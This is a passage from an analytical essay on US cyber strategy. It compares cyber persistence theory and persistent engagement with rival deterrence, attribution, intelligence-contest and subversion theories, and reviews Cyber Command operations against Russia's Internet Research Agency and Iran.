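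Harknett argues that a state can defend itself in cyberspace, but only for the moment. Blocking an intrusion barely reduces the attacker's ability to try again the next day, because the attacker has lost only some time and perhaps a tool, rather than a division or a bomber. A state therefore cannot make itself safe by wearing the enemy down, and has to keep acting. *Cyber Persistence Theory* states the contrast in a formula that Ward (2023) repeats in a review of the book: conventional security rests in the presence of war, nuclear security in its absence, and cyber security in the alternative to war.

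Harknett's argument does not fit easily with the attrition that Nakasone and Sulmeyer hoped for. If he is right, Cyber Command will not exhaust Russia's hackers however long it goes on. It can only stay ahead of them, and it must keep up the effort every year to do so.

Also, the comparison only explains why a threat of *cyber* retaliation might not deter an attacker, who can hope to block the retaliation or recover from it. But a state can answer an intrusion with sanctions, prosecutions or missiles, and the harm they cause does not depend on the properties of computer networks. To show that deterrence as a whole fails, the theorists must also explain why threats of these responses would not prevent intrusions.

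### The cyber fait accompli

The theorists argue that most hackers take things too small to be worth a serious response. They call such a gain a "cyber fait accompli."

In ordinary strategy, a fait accompli is a limited gain that one state takes, betting that the victim will accept the loss rather than fight to reverse it. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the usual modern example. The political scientist Dan Altman found that such land grabs are more likely to succeed without causing a war when they stop short of a line the victim has drawn against the use of force. *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace* (Fischerkeller 2020) adapts the idea. A hacker who copies a company's designs gains by finding a weakness and using it, without making a demand or threat or needing any concession from the victim. The theorists therefore say that exploitation, not coercion, is the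 normal way to gain in cyberspace.

Fischerkeller thinks a fait accompli in cyberspace differs from one on land in two ways. First, the opportunity on land comes from a badly drawn red line, such as a border whose exact position is disputed, and a government can remove the opportunity by making the line clearer. In cyberspace the opportunity comes from a flaw in the software, which a clearer declaration doesn't fix. Second, a strip of territory is usually a marginal gain, while a hacker can repeat a small theft thousands of times.

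The theorists' favourite example of such accumulation is North Korea. In 2016 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the country that supporters called the toughest ever. In August 2019 a UN panel of experts estimated that North Korea had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes, partly by hacking banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. No single theft would have justified a war, but together the thefts helped the regime pay for missiles that could reach the United States. Fischerkeller also cites estimates that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs the American economy between $250 billion and $600 billion a year. The true figure is highly uncertain, but even a loss far below that range would support his point.

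To show why red lines can't keep up, he cites the Microsoft Windows flaw that became public in April 2017 under the name EternalBlue. Within seven months, attackers had used it for ransomware, a purely destructive attack disguised as ransomware, theft from bank customers and secret cryptocurrency mining. A government that wanted to forbid all these uses by threat would have had to guess them in advance or forbid each one after the damage. It could have fixed the flaw without knowing how attackers planned to use it.

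This argument supports fixing flaws more strongly than it counts against using threats. A government can threaten to respond to a kind of harm, such as shutting down hospitals, without predicting which flaw an attacker will use. Two of the four uses also look like ordinary crime, which nobody had proposed to deter by military means. One of Fischerkeller's examples of a successful remedy required no operation abroad. The National Security Agency found a serious flaw in Windows 10 and told Microsoft, which released a fix in January 2020. The theorists rightly count this as seizing the initiative, but a supporter of purely defensive security would have done the same.

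Harknett has since loosened the definition. In the 2020 version, the attacker keeps the gain because the victim "chooses to relent". In the later version, the victim may also be unable to respond or unaware of the loss. The change fits the facts better, since many victims find out years later or never. But a victim who doesn't know about a theft hasn't decided to tolerate it, so the comparison to a land grab becomes rather weak, and almost any successful spying now meets the definition. Scholars who regard cyber conflict as mainly an intelligence contest would say this is because most cyber conflict is spying.

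### Agreed competition and tacit bargaining

The theorists use the idea of "agreed competition" to explain why states that constantly take things from one another have not ended up at war. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, took the idea from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's "agreed battle", a fight in which both sides observe limits that they may never have discussed. Kahn thought a side could get ahead in such a fight either by threatening to break the limits, as in deterrence, or by accepting them and fighting better inside them. Persistent engagement is a strategy of the second kind.

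Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, put the lower limit of agreed competition at inactivity and the upper limit just below effects equivalent to an armed attack. They argue that states stay below the upper limit because crossing it would give the victim a legal right to respond with conventional weapons, and because a cyber war would probably be long, expensive and indecisive. States also have less reason to risk war if they are getting what they want without one.

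Below the ceiling, rivals compete by hitting more systems (which the authors call widening) and by involving more third parties (compounding). They can also intensify a campaign by making its effects more frequent, longer, more visible or more damaging. The authors count a move as escalation out of the competition only when it causes physical damage. They think Kahn's escalation ladder is the wrong image for this competition and prefer grappling, in which the competitors are always in contact and nobody throws a punch.

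The rivals are supposed to learn the finer rules through tacit bargaining, in which they act, watch the reaction and adjust. If Cyber Command disrupted every attempt to get into American voting systems but left ordinary espionage against diplomats alone, Russia might work out, without being told, which of the two Washington really minded. On this account, the outer limits are already understood, but the rules inside them are still forming, and a more active United States would help to form them. This does not imply that the United States has accepted Chinese theft or Russian election interference.

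The voting example also shows how tacit bargaining could fail, since Russia would have to see a pattern in operations that Cyber Command mostly keeps secret. The outer limits are also less clear than the theorists suggest, because governments have not settled what counts as an armed attack. By relying on tacit bargaining, the theorists also bring back some of what they had rejected. A state that disrupts certain operations to teach a rival not to attempt them is trying to influence the rival's choices, and someone like Schelling would have recognised this as related to coercion.

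The authors are candid that agreed competition could break down. In 2019 they named three dangers:

- Some states may try to make seriously disruptive operations seem normal.
- Rivals may misjudge the limits and escalate without meaning to.
- A state that keeps losing the competition may decide to break out of it and use force while it still can.

The last danger, that steady losses make a rival desperate, implies that a country that gets far ahead should hold back. The authors said so in 2018, and they also thought that dominance in cyberspace could not last. Yet Healey and Snyder quote Sutton as saying that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". A government that seeks dominance through persistent engagement is no longer following the theory behind the doctrine, so its predictions of stability do not apply.

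### Where the theorists think deterrence may still work

The theory is narrower than Harknett's 2017 statement that deterrence could not work in cyberspace. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in a letter to the editor of *Joint Force Quarterly*, wrote that deterrence may succeed against cyber operations whose effects are equivalent to an armed attack, but that below that level it "patently does not provide security". They were answering James Van de Velde, who had described persistent engagement as a way to put cyber deterrence into practice. They insisted that it was an alternative to deterrence, although they allowed that persistent operations might have a "deterrent effect" as a by-product.

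The theory depends on this limit because it needs deterrence to work above the armed-attack threshold. Rivals keep their operations below that threshold partly because they fear a military response, which is deterrence by punishment. Without that fear, little would keep agreed competition below the threshold except the attackers' own judgment that destruction would not benefit them. It would therefore be misleading to say that the theorists have disproved deterrence. Nye, who thinks that governments should concentrate on deterring the most important attacks, could accept much of their argument.

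Some operations are hard to place on either side of the threshold. Volt Typhoon has footholds in American infrastructure but has so far done nothing like an armed attack with them. Yet the most likely reason to want a foothold in a power grid is to be able to threaten or damage the grid later. Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote in 2019 that holding targets at risk for future use does not suit competition below armed conflict, which rewards constant action, but China seems to disagree. The theorists could reply that Volt Typhoon is preparing for a war, where different rules apply, but then much of what worries the US government falls outside the area where they say deterrence fails.

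They are also cautious about crises. In *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2021), Fischerkeller points out that nobody has used cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and that academic research gives no grounds for confidence that doing so would be safe. His critics share this concern. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis argue that stability depends on the political situation. States can use hacking to relieve tension when relations are fairly calm, but in an acute crisis they may be tempted to use their cyber capabilities early, because these work best when they are unexpected.

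### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows how the argument is supposed to work. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a rival attempts 1,000 intrusions a year, that 60% of them succeed, and that each success costs the defender 1 unit. The defender loses

1,000 × 0.60 × 1 = 600 units a year.

The defender could punish the rival, but it would lose 20 units by doing so, perhaps through reduced trade and the risk of a wider conflict. It won't accept that loss to answer an intrusion that did 1 unit of harm. The rival knows this, so the threat is not credible for any single intrusion, and all 600 go unpunished.

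Now suppose the defender starts disrupting the rival's servers and warning potential victims, and the success rate falls from 60% to 40%. Annual losses drop by 200 units, to 400. The theory's main attraction is that the defender can achieve this without convincing the rival of anything, even if the rival doesn't know who is responsible.

A defender of deterrence would object to punishing a single intrusion rather than the whole campaign. A 20-unit punishment for the campaign is worthwhile if it prevents more than 20 successful intrusions, or about 3% of a year's total. The difficulty is then to say when a string of small thefts becomes one large offence, and to make the rival believe it.

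The calculation also assumes that the rival keeps making 1,000 attempts. The rival might instead move people into defence, as Cyber Command hoped in 2018, or try harder.

| Does the defender engage? | What the rival does | Attempts | Success rate | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Carries on as before | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Yes | Carries on as before | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Yes | Moves people to defence | 800 | 40% | 320 |
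| Yes | Tries harder | 1,500 | 40% | 600 |
| No | Tries harder anyway | 1,500 | 60% | 900 |

If the rival responds with 1,500 attempts, losses return to 600, and the defender is worse off than before because it also has to pay for the operations. If those cost 50 units a year, 1,375 attempts are enough to cancel the benefit.

### Healey's objection and the theorists' reply

Healey has argued since 2018 that something like the outcome in the fourth row of the table could happen. He complained that Cyber Command had written its vision without considering that years of active operations might fail and make miscalculation more likely. Healey and Caudill (2020) warned that persistent engagement might encourage attacks instead of discouraging them.

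Healey and Snyder have since made this point in terms of feedback. Negative feedback keeps a system stable by correcting disturbances, as when a thermostat switches the heating off because the temperature has risen. Positive feedback amplifies disturbances, as when each side in a feud answers an insult with a worse one. Persistent engagement will make cyberspace more stable only if rivals respond to disruption by doing less, but Healey and Snyder see several reasons to expect them to do more.

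The main problem is that each rival thinks it needs offensive operations. On this account, Putin feels safe only when the West is unstable, Xi wants to steal technology and be able to threaten American infrastructure, and the United States is reluctant to give up its advantages. Political scientists call the result a security dilemma. When the United States disrupts a Russian unit to protect itself, Russia sees a threat and expands its forces, which the United States then takes as proof that it was right.

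The rivals also disagree about what counts as a move. According to the US intelligence community, Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he believed that the United States was behind the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal. If that is right, he was retaliating for things that Washington did not regard as attacks. It is hard to see how two governments could bargain tacitly towards common rules when one is responding to moves that the other doesn't know it has made.

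Stuxnet may be another example of what Healey fears, where the victim stays below the armed-attack threshold but hits many more targets. Fischerkeller and Harknett list it among three operations that caused physical damage without setting off an escalating spiral. The other two are a 2008 explosion on a pipeline in Turkey, which they believe hackers caused, and damage to a German steel mill. Stuxnet did not lead to a war, but Iranian officials vowed revenge for it in the spring of 2012, as Michael Warner of Cyber Command recounts in *Ten Years In*, and Iranian hackers attacked nearly 50 American financial institutions in 2012 and 2013. Iran may also have had other motives for those attacks, including sanctions.

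The theorists have replied to this kind of worry in several ways, some better than others. In one reply, they distinguish escalation from interaction. A rival that goes from 1,000 attempts to 1,500 has widened its campaign, but it is still competing within the agreed limits, so it has not escalated. This is a reasonable answer to people who fear a war, but it does not address whether the defender is better off, because the 200 units are lost whether or not the increase counts as escalation.

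In 2018 Fischerkeller and Harknett also warned that adversaries would at first react to persistent engagement with conspicuous operations of little strategic importance, to frighten Washington into abandoning it. They advised policymakers to expect some trouble and stay with the strategy. If instability lasted, they thought the cause would be "ineffective or non-existent persistent engagement". They argued that a state that failed to contest its rivals would fall behind until it was tempted to use force, while rivals that all persisted would keep one another in balance.

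Together, these two replies make the theory very hard to test. Its supporters can treat a fall in attacks as evidence that engagement is working, an initial rise as the expected pushback, and a continued rise as a sign of too little engagement. Healey asked in 2018 how long success would take and what would count as failure. He and Snyder observe that eight years later there has been no obvious reduction in hostile activity, and that the only response the theory allows in that case is to "defend forward harder". The theorists never set a deadline, but eight years is surely too long for the initial pushback to last.

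Their best reply is in the last row of the table. Warner argues that states will seek strategic gains through cyberspace "whether we respond or not", because it is a cheap and fairly safe way to get them. If the rival would have made 1,500 attempts anyway, a defender that did nothing would lose 900 units a year. Engagement then saves 300 of those units, more than in the original example, even though losses are no lower than before it began. Losses also total 600 in the failure Healey describes, so an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell the two cases apart.

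Healey and Snyder treat the lack of an obvious reduction in attacks as telling. It counts against Cyber Command's more hopeful promise that rivals would attack less, but it does not show that engagement provoked anything. Chatham House, the London research institute, found no evidence at the time it wrote that persistent engagement had contributed significantly to the instability critics feared, though it reported that a French cyber commander worried American operations were "relatively aggressive".

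Healey and Snyder cite one case that bears more directly on deterrence. From 2013 the Obama administration pressed China at every level to stop stealing commercial secrets, and China later cut such operations drastically, according to American officials and the security company FireEye. Schelling would call this pressure compellence. It apparently worked far below the armed-attack threshold, where the theorists say coercive strategies don't provide security. The effect may not have lasted, since in 2020 Fischerkeller described Chinese theft as an extensive and continuing campaign. But even a few years' reduction would be a better result than any Cyber Command has publicly shown for its operations against China.

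Settling the dispute would require knowing what rivals would have done if the United States had left them alone. A researcher with access to classified records could compare the foreign units that Cyber Command disrupted with similar units that it did not. If the disrupted units went on to attempt more intrusions than the others, Healey would be right about the feedback. If both groups grew at the same rate and the disrupted units succeeded less often, the theorists would have a strong case.

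## Rival theories and the defence of cyber deterrence

Healey worries about what persistent engagement might provoke. Other critics dispute its premise that deterrence cannot protect networks from operations that fall short of an armed attack. Some think its theorists dismissed deterrence only because they defined it too narrowly. Others think that persistent engagement is itself a kind of deterrence, or that most hacking is spying, which no government seriously expects to deter.

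### Deterrence in the broad sense

Nye thinks nuclear weapons are a misleading comparison for cyber deterrence. The United States tried to prevent nuclear attack completely, and a single failure would have been a disaster, but it deters crime only imperfectly and still finds the effort worthwhile. Nye puts hacking in the same category as crime. None of his four restraints (punishment, denial, entanglement and norms) has to stop every attack, and one may work where another fails.

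Entanglement restrains a government when an attack would also harm its own interests. In 2009 the People's Liberation Army urged China's leaders to sell some of their dollar holdings, to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out how much this would cost China, and the leaders sided with the bank. Nye expects similar reasoning to discourage China from attacking the American power grid, but not North Korea, which has few economic ties to lose.

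Norms restrain states because breaking them damages a state's reputation, but they can take decades to form. In 1954 and 1955 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Eisenhower that defending Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam and some islands near Taiwan would require nuclear weapons. Eisenhower refused to use them, and after seventy years of non-use the same advice would be shocking. In cyberspace, Nye would like a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, rather than a ban on possessing code, which nobody could verify. A UN group of government experts took this approach in 2015.

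Nye's best evidence for punishment is the American pressure on China over commercial spying. The 2014 indictments looked like a failure at first, because China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015, Washington raised the possibility of sanctions. That September, in an agreement with Obama, Xi Jinping accepted the distinction between spying for commercial advantage and other spying, which China had previously rejected, and promised not to support the commercial kind. Nye wrote that China had changed its declared policy, "and perhaps its behavior as well".

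The persistence theorists draw the opposite lesson. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019), in *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition*, point out that the agreement did not curb the theft for long, and that Washington then resorted to more indictments. A threat that works for a year or two before it needs renewing would be useless as nuclear deterrence, but it is a fairly good result by the standards of policing.

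The two sides debated directly in the autumn of 2017 in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?*, where Harknett and Nye (2017) discussed Nye's article in the journal *International Security*. Their positions that year were less directly opposed than the title suggests. C4ISRNET reported in July that Harknett did not object to deterrence as a goal, only to using it in an environment that did not suit it. In *Cyber Persistence*, an October presentation to the National Academies, Harknett (2017) complained that American strategy and research remained "locked incorrectly in a deterrence paradigm".

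Harknett was making a claim about cyberspace as a whole. Nye argues that whether deterrence works depends on "who and what", so a threat might stop China from blacking out a city but not stop a criminal gang. Harknett's claim is therefore much easier to refute, since one clear success for deterrence would disprove a universal version of it, while Nye's position allows for any number of failures.

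Nye took his broad definition of deterrence partly from the strategist Glenn Snyder, who acknowledged in 1961 that even an aggressor's own conscience might restrain it. By 2019 Nye also accepted a role for the new doctrine, in the Taipei Times column he wrote that was mentioned earlier.

This definition is so broad that almost any restraint by anyone counts as a success for deterrence. Nye regards the choice of definition as mainly semantic, which is fair as long as nobody uses the success of one means of deterrence as evidence that another works. If China leaves the American grid alone to protect its exports, for example, that is not evidence that it fears Cyber Command.

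### Engagement as a form of deterrence

James Miller, a former undersecretary of defense for policy, and Neal Pollard, a former intelligence officer, support persistent engagement but also want to keep deterrence. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition and Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), they expect a more active Cyber Command to frustrate adversaries and impose consequences on them at important moments. Adversaries would then learn which operations were not worth attempting.

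Miller and Pollard dislike the idea of agreed competition. They argue that states rarely hack for purely cyber reasons, so it is a mistake to study cyber competition by itself. They trace Iran's attacks on banks and on Saudi Aramco to Stuxnet, sanctions on Iranian oil and Saudi decisions about oil production. A policymaker who imagined a separate cyber contest might answer hacking only with hacking, and be surprised when a rival answered American hacking with something else. Miller and Pollard also object to calling theft "agreed" when "egregious" would be more accurate. And an agreement confined to cyberspace would achieve little if Russia could sabotage an election by physical means instead.

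Fischerkeller and Harknett replied that "agreed" describes how states behave and does not imply approval. If engagement drove a rival out of cyberspace and into other kinds of interference, they regarded this as the expected result of success and wanted the rest of the government to be ready for it. They saw no reason for their concept to discourage sanctions or indictments, which Washington was already using. These are good answers to most of the criticism.

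The reply leaves one of Miller and Pollard's points unanswered. The theorists had advised a country that is far ahead to hold back, in case the loser resorts to force. Miller and Pollard noticed that a country that holds back for this reason has been deterred, in the same competition where the theorists say deterrence doesn't fit. The reply explains how American military strength keeps rivals from escalating to armed conflict, but not why fear of escalation should restrain the United States and not its rivals.

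The theorists' main defence is to distinguish a deterrence strategy from a deterrent effect. A government with a deterrence strategy threatens to act and hopes it won't have to, whereas one practising persistent engagement acts anyway, and some of its opponents may give up as a result. The distinction matters for deciding what counts as failure. If Russia keeps attempting cyber operations, a deterrence strategy has failed, but persistent engagement may still be working.

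In a 2017 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Uri Tor proposed cumulative deterrence, which falls between the two. He drew on Israel's experience with enemies it could neither defeat for good nor frighten into lasting peace. Tor expects attacks to happen, but he argues that each response adds to the effect of earlier ones until the opponent attacks less often or less severely. The defender has to respond again when the effect wears off. In cyberspace this has an advantage over a single red line, because a defender can let one intrusion pass without losing its credibility.

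Secrecy is as much an obstacle here as it is to tacit bargaining. Israel's enemies seldom doubted who was attacking them, but a hacking unit whose server stops working may think its own technicians caused the failure.

The unit might also become less careful. Jun (2022), in *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy*, examines the hope that repeated operations will gradually persuade adversaries to spend more on defence and give up future campaigns. She thinks this may happen with some opponents, but that others may care more about completing a mission than about managing its risks, and conclude that they need to work faster and with less care.

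In their 2023 letter answering James Van de Velde, Fischerkeller and colleagues denied that persistent engagement is a form of deterrence. They also argued that cyber activities alone do not deter because they are of little use for coercion. In their view, cyber operations help deter war mainly through work done beforehand, such as securing military networks, helping allies and undermining an enemy's confidence in its own systems.

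Van de Velde also argued that daily competition takes effort away from preparing for a war. The theorists replied that the two overlap a great deal, because daily operations train the force and find targets it could use later. But they conceded that a war would require access to "specialized hard targets" and custom tools, which daily competition does not automatically provide. A command with too few skilled operators would therefore have to choose between the two even if everyone agreed on what to call persistent engagement.

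### Denial through disruption

Borghard and Lonergan, two West Point scholars, agree with the theorists that threats of punishment suit cyberspace badly. They base their model of cyber deterrence on conventional war instead of nuclear war. An army can deter an invasion without threatening cities if it convinces the enemy's generals that their plan will fail. They argue that the equivalent in cyberspace is to weaken an attacker's ability to operate through counter-cyber operations against its infrastructure and tools. Stronger defences at home would help but would not be enough.

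Both had served on the Solarium Commission, which may explain why their theory gives defend forward a place within deterrence. Their theory is still more exact than the commission's, because it identifies who has to be persuaded (the people planning the next intrusion) and of what (that the intrusion will fail or won't be worth it).

Denial is most likely to work against attackers with limited time and money. Nye compares it to crime prevention, in which a better lock persuades a burglar to try elsewhere, and he thinks good defences could eliminate most attacks by unsophisticated hackers. A major intelligence agency has the resources to keep trying, but denial could still work against one if the agency had to spend years regaining what it had lost, or if it cared about a deadline such as an election.

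The theorists answered in the 2023 letter that "attritional denial", like punishment, is a threat of future action, and that both had failed below the threshold of armed conflict. The reason, in Harknett's account of the cyber environment, is that a blocked attacker loses little and can try again the next day. This claim is testable, and it is unlikely to be equally true of all attackers, because losing access that took two years to obtain may not be as trivial as losing a rented server.

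Some supporters of deterrence think denial is not enough. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* argues that states should hold one another accountable for breaking norms and international law, and punish violators collectively, which brings back the problem of identifying them.

### A model of uncertain attribution

One of the oldest arguments against cyber deterrence is that the defender may not know who attacked. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) used a formal model to work out the consequences of this uncertainty. In the model, one defender faces several potential attackers. After an attack, the defender sees evidence that may point to the wrong attacker. The defender can retaliate against one or more of them, but wants to hit only the guilty one.

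According to the paper, an attacker that becomes more aggressive unintentionally encourages others to attack more. The defender then has more reason to suspect that attacker and less reason to suspect the others, so it is safer for the others to attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. States A and B each attack ten times a year. The evidence points to the right state 80% of the time and to the wrong one 20%. In a typical year it points to B ten times, and B is guilty in eight of those cases. The defender retaliates whenever it is at least 75% sure, so B can expect punishment for most of its attacks.

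Now A increases its attacks to 30 a year. The evidence still points correctly to B eight times, but it also points to B six times for attacks that A carried out. Assuming the defender knows roughly how active each state is, its confidence that B is guilty when the evidence points that way falls to

8 / (8 + 6) = 57%.

This is too low for retaliation. B can now more than double its own attacks, to 22 a year, before the evidence against it is again strong enough to justify retaliation.

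Baliga and colleagues found that deterrence improves when the defender has fewer false alarms, and when it misses an attack that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong state. But deterrence can get worse if the defender detects more attacks that are hard to attribute. Suppose A and B are back at ten attacks each, and the defender starts noticing another ten by each of them, with evidence that points to the right attacker only half the time. If it can't tell the hard cases from the easy ones, evidence against B will be right only 13 times out of 20, or 65%, and the defender will stop retaliating.

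More certainty can also weaken deterrence. In the original example, further investigation might divide the cases that point to B into two equal groups, one 95% certain and the other 65%. The defender would then retaliate in only half as many of these cases as before. It would punish fewer innocent states, but B would have less to fear.

The authors also show that a defender does better if it can commit to retaliation in advance, but that the best commitment does not always call for more retaliation after every kind of evidence. Schelling's point about assurance suggests one reason: a state has less to gain by not attacking if it expects to be punished for attacks by others.

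They drew practical advice from this in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), which recommends retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. In a 2019 presentation for NSI, a research company, they advise concentrating retaliation on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that focusing only on China and Russia tempts others to become more aggressive. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy had concentrated on those two countries.

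This counts against the claim that uncertain attribution makes deterrence impossible. It makes deterrence weaker and harder to manage, but attackers in the model still respond to the chance of punishment. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) presents a later model with some outcomes in which a defender with imperfect attribution deters an attacker by signalling that it can retaliate.

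The persistence theorists can accept these results, because their case rests mainly on a different claim, that most intrusions are too small to be worth punishing even when everyone knows who carried them out. Baliga and colleagues assume a defender that wants to retaliate against the guilty party, so their model cannot settle whether a real government would want to. The model also highlights an advantage of persistent engagement, which is that a defender can shut down the server behind an attack without deciding which government is responsible.

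### Spying and subversion

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who has been a scholar in residence at Cyber Command, proposed in 2019 that cyber conflict is mostly an intelligence contest. Rivals in such a contest try to collect more and better information than the other side and use it more effectively. They also undermine each other's morale and institutions, sabotage each other's capabilities, and prepare sources for a future war. Spy agencies did all of this before computers. No government expected to deter foreign spies altogether, or thought that repeatedly catching them meant it was losing a war.

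This account explains some restraint that the other theories must attribute to fear or tacit agreement, because spies who break things are more likely to be caught. Jun notes that the Russian hackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds most likely chose not to exploit most of the systems open to them, since doing so would have increased the risk of being discovered and losing the targets they most wanted. On Rovner's account, a government should judge an operation mainly by the intelligence it gains or loses, so it would be slower than Cyber Command to disturb an intruder it could watch.

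Fischerkeller and Harknett deny that agreed competition is only a new version of espionage or sabotage. They argue that the scale is different. A traditional spy might photograph the plans of one aircraft, but a hacking campaign can take the research of a whole industry. Their strongest example is North Korea's bank thefts, which are hard to call intelligence work because the stolen money is useful whether or not the thieves learn anything. The disagreement over China's thefts is narrower. Both sides call them large-scale spying but differ over whether spying on that scale can shift the balance of power.

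Lennart Maschmeyer agrees with Rovner that people exaggerate what hacking can do, but for a different reason. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he treats cyber operations as subversion, which means secretly turning an opponent's own systems against it. A subverter wants speed, intense effects and control, but more of one tends to mean less of the other two. An attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 took months to prepare and, by Nye's account, cut power to about 225,000 users for three to six hours. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did far more damage, but it spread well beyond Ukraine and hit Russian companies too.

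If Maschmeyer is right, threats of cyberattack are weak because the attacker can't promise much, and disruptive cyber campaigns will seldom shift the balance of power either. This only partly weakens the theorists' case for treating cyber operations as strategically important, because most of their examples are thefts, which can be slow and don't need intense effects.

The trilemma also suggests a drawback of persistent engagement. If hackers expect Cyber Command to discover them soon, they have to hurry, and according to Maschmeyer, hurrying reduces their control. Jun describes how, in 2021, Chinese operators who expected a patch for Microsoft's email servers rushed to install backdoors on hundreds of thousands of them, which criminals and other states could then use. The pressure came from a patch rather than an American operation, so the case shows only that deadlines can make hackers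 reckless. It is still a reason to doubt that disruption always makes them more cautious.

### Why a rival would accept limits

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment accepts much of *Cyber Persistence Theory*'s argument about deterrence. In *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022), he is persuaded that threats of violence won't stop intrusions that do far less harm than the threatened response. But he objects that the book then needs some other way to change what rivals do.

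The book's answer is for the United States to announce which systems it considers off-limits under international law, and to use cyber countermeasures against states that interfere with them. Over time, repeated violations and responses would establish rules of customary law. Perkovich thinks this is worth trying but sees no reason why Russia, Iran or North Korea would go along with it. They are poor, isolated or under sanctions, and hacking leaves them better off. They also assume that Washington would interpret any rule in its own favour. China might want rules, since it has wealth and intellectual property to protect, but it would want to help write them.

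He also complains that the authors never describe the countermeasures they have in mind. They may have to keep these secret, but doing so hurts their own plan, because other countries are unlikely to support American rules if they can't tell how American operations differ from Russian ones. Perkovich concludes that tacit bargaining is too ambiguous to rely on alone, and Jun likewise calls for explicit negotiation.

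This criticism is the most damaging because it applies even if the theorists are right about deterrence. The United States does not need Moscow's cooperation to make intrusions fail, but to establish rules it has to get Moscow to choose restraint, which requires offering or threatening something.

### Disputes that evidence could settle

Some of these arguments are only about words. If Cyber Command shut down a Russian server and the unit behind it gave up, Nye would call it deterrence, Van de Velde would call it cyber deterrence put into practice, and Harknett would call it a deterrent effect, but all three could agree on what had happened. Much of the dispute over whether sabotage belongs to "intelligence" or "competition" is also only about words.

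Other disagreements imply different observations:

| Account | What an observer should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Punishment | Attempts fall after a credible threat, before anyone disrupts a server |
| Cumulative deterrence | Attempts fall after a series of responses, then recover if the responses stop |
| Denial by disruption | Attempts fall as failures mount, most of all among attackers with few resources |
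| Uncertain attribution | When one state attacks more, states that defenders could mistake for it attack more too |
| Cyber persistence | Fewer attempts succeed while engagement continues, even if their number doesn't fall |
| Intelligence contest | Hackers avoid damage where it would cost them valuable access |
| Subversion | Fast or intense operations often go out of control, whatever the defender does |

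Several of these theories could be true at once, of different countries or different kinds of hacking. Everybody cites the fact that no state has used a cyberattack to cripple another great power, but it is the hardest fact to interpret because each theory can explain it. Nye can credit fear of retaliation, and the persistent engagement theorists can credit agreed competition, which depends partly on that fear. Rovner would point to the value of staying hidden, and Maschmeyer to the difficulty of doing enough damage while keeping it under control.

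Some evidence suggests that fear of retaliation restrains states. Jun cites reports that the US government considered cyberattacks on Russia over the 2016 election, but held back because Russia might attack American infrastructure in return. She warns that if fear is the main restraint, even a purely defensive operation could weaken it. If the United States expelled Chinese hackers from its grid during a crisis, China would lose its means of retaliation and might think the United States was preparing to attack. If states hold back because sabotage is difficult, expelling the hackers carries less of that risk, but the restraint will weaken as states get better at sabotage.

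## What the known operations achieved

Cyber Command has run thousands of operations since 2018, but outsiders know enough to judge the results of only a few. Most of these seem to have worked for between a day and a couple of months. Examples of a rival changing course afterwards are much harder to find, and the best candidate is a criminal gang.

### Russia's Internet Research Agency, 2018

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media, including during the 2016 election. On the day of the November 2018 midterms, Cyber Command cut off its internet access. Ellen Nakashima reported this in the Washington Post the following February, citing unnamed officials, and President Trump confirmed it to a columnist at the same newspaper in July 2020. Cyber Command kept the agency offline through election day and for about a day afterward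 to keep it from spreading doubts about the results while states counted votes.

A Russian news site connected to the agency said the attackers had damaged an office server and wiped others abroad, but had failed to stop the site from publishing. Both sides had an interest in their own accounts, which agree on little except that an attack took place.

Even a day's interruption could have been useful, since a rumour about election day has much less effect a week later. But it is not publicly known what the agency was planning to post, and most of its work in 2016 was spread over months.

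Cyber Command also tried persuasion. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that the command was messaging individual Russian operatives to tell them that Americans had identified them. This was fairly traditional deterrence, because the messages told particular people what to stop doing and hinted at consequences if they didn't.

Russian interference continued. In September 2020 Facebook removed a fake news outlet that it traced to people from the Internet Research Agency, and Nakasone later told the Senate that Cyber Command had run more than two dozen operations to counter foreign threats to that year's election. The agency closed in 2023 after its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a mutiny against the Russian military leadership that was unrelated to Cyber Command. In April 2026, General Rudd told the Senate Armed Services Committee that it was "reasonable to expect" foreign interference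 in that year's midterms too (*To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). He did not know whether Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) had yet set up the joint group they had used to protect earlier elections.

### Iran's Revolutionary Guards, 2019

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, after a series of attacks on oil tankers that Washington also blamed on Iran. Trump called off an air strike at the last moment but let a cyber operation go ahead. The first press reports described an attack on computers that the Revolutionary Guards used to control missile launches. In August the New York Times, citing senior officials, reported that the operation had also wiped a database the Guards used to plan attacks on tankers, and that the Guards were still trying to recover the information.

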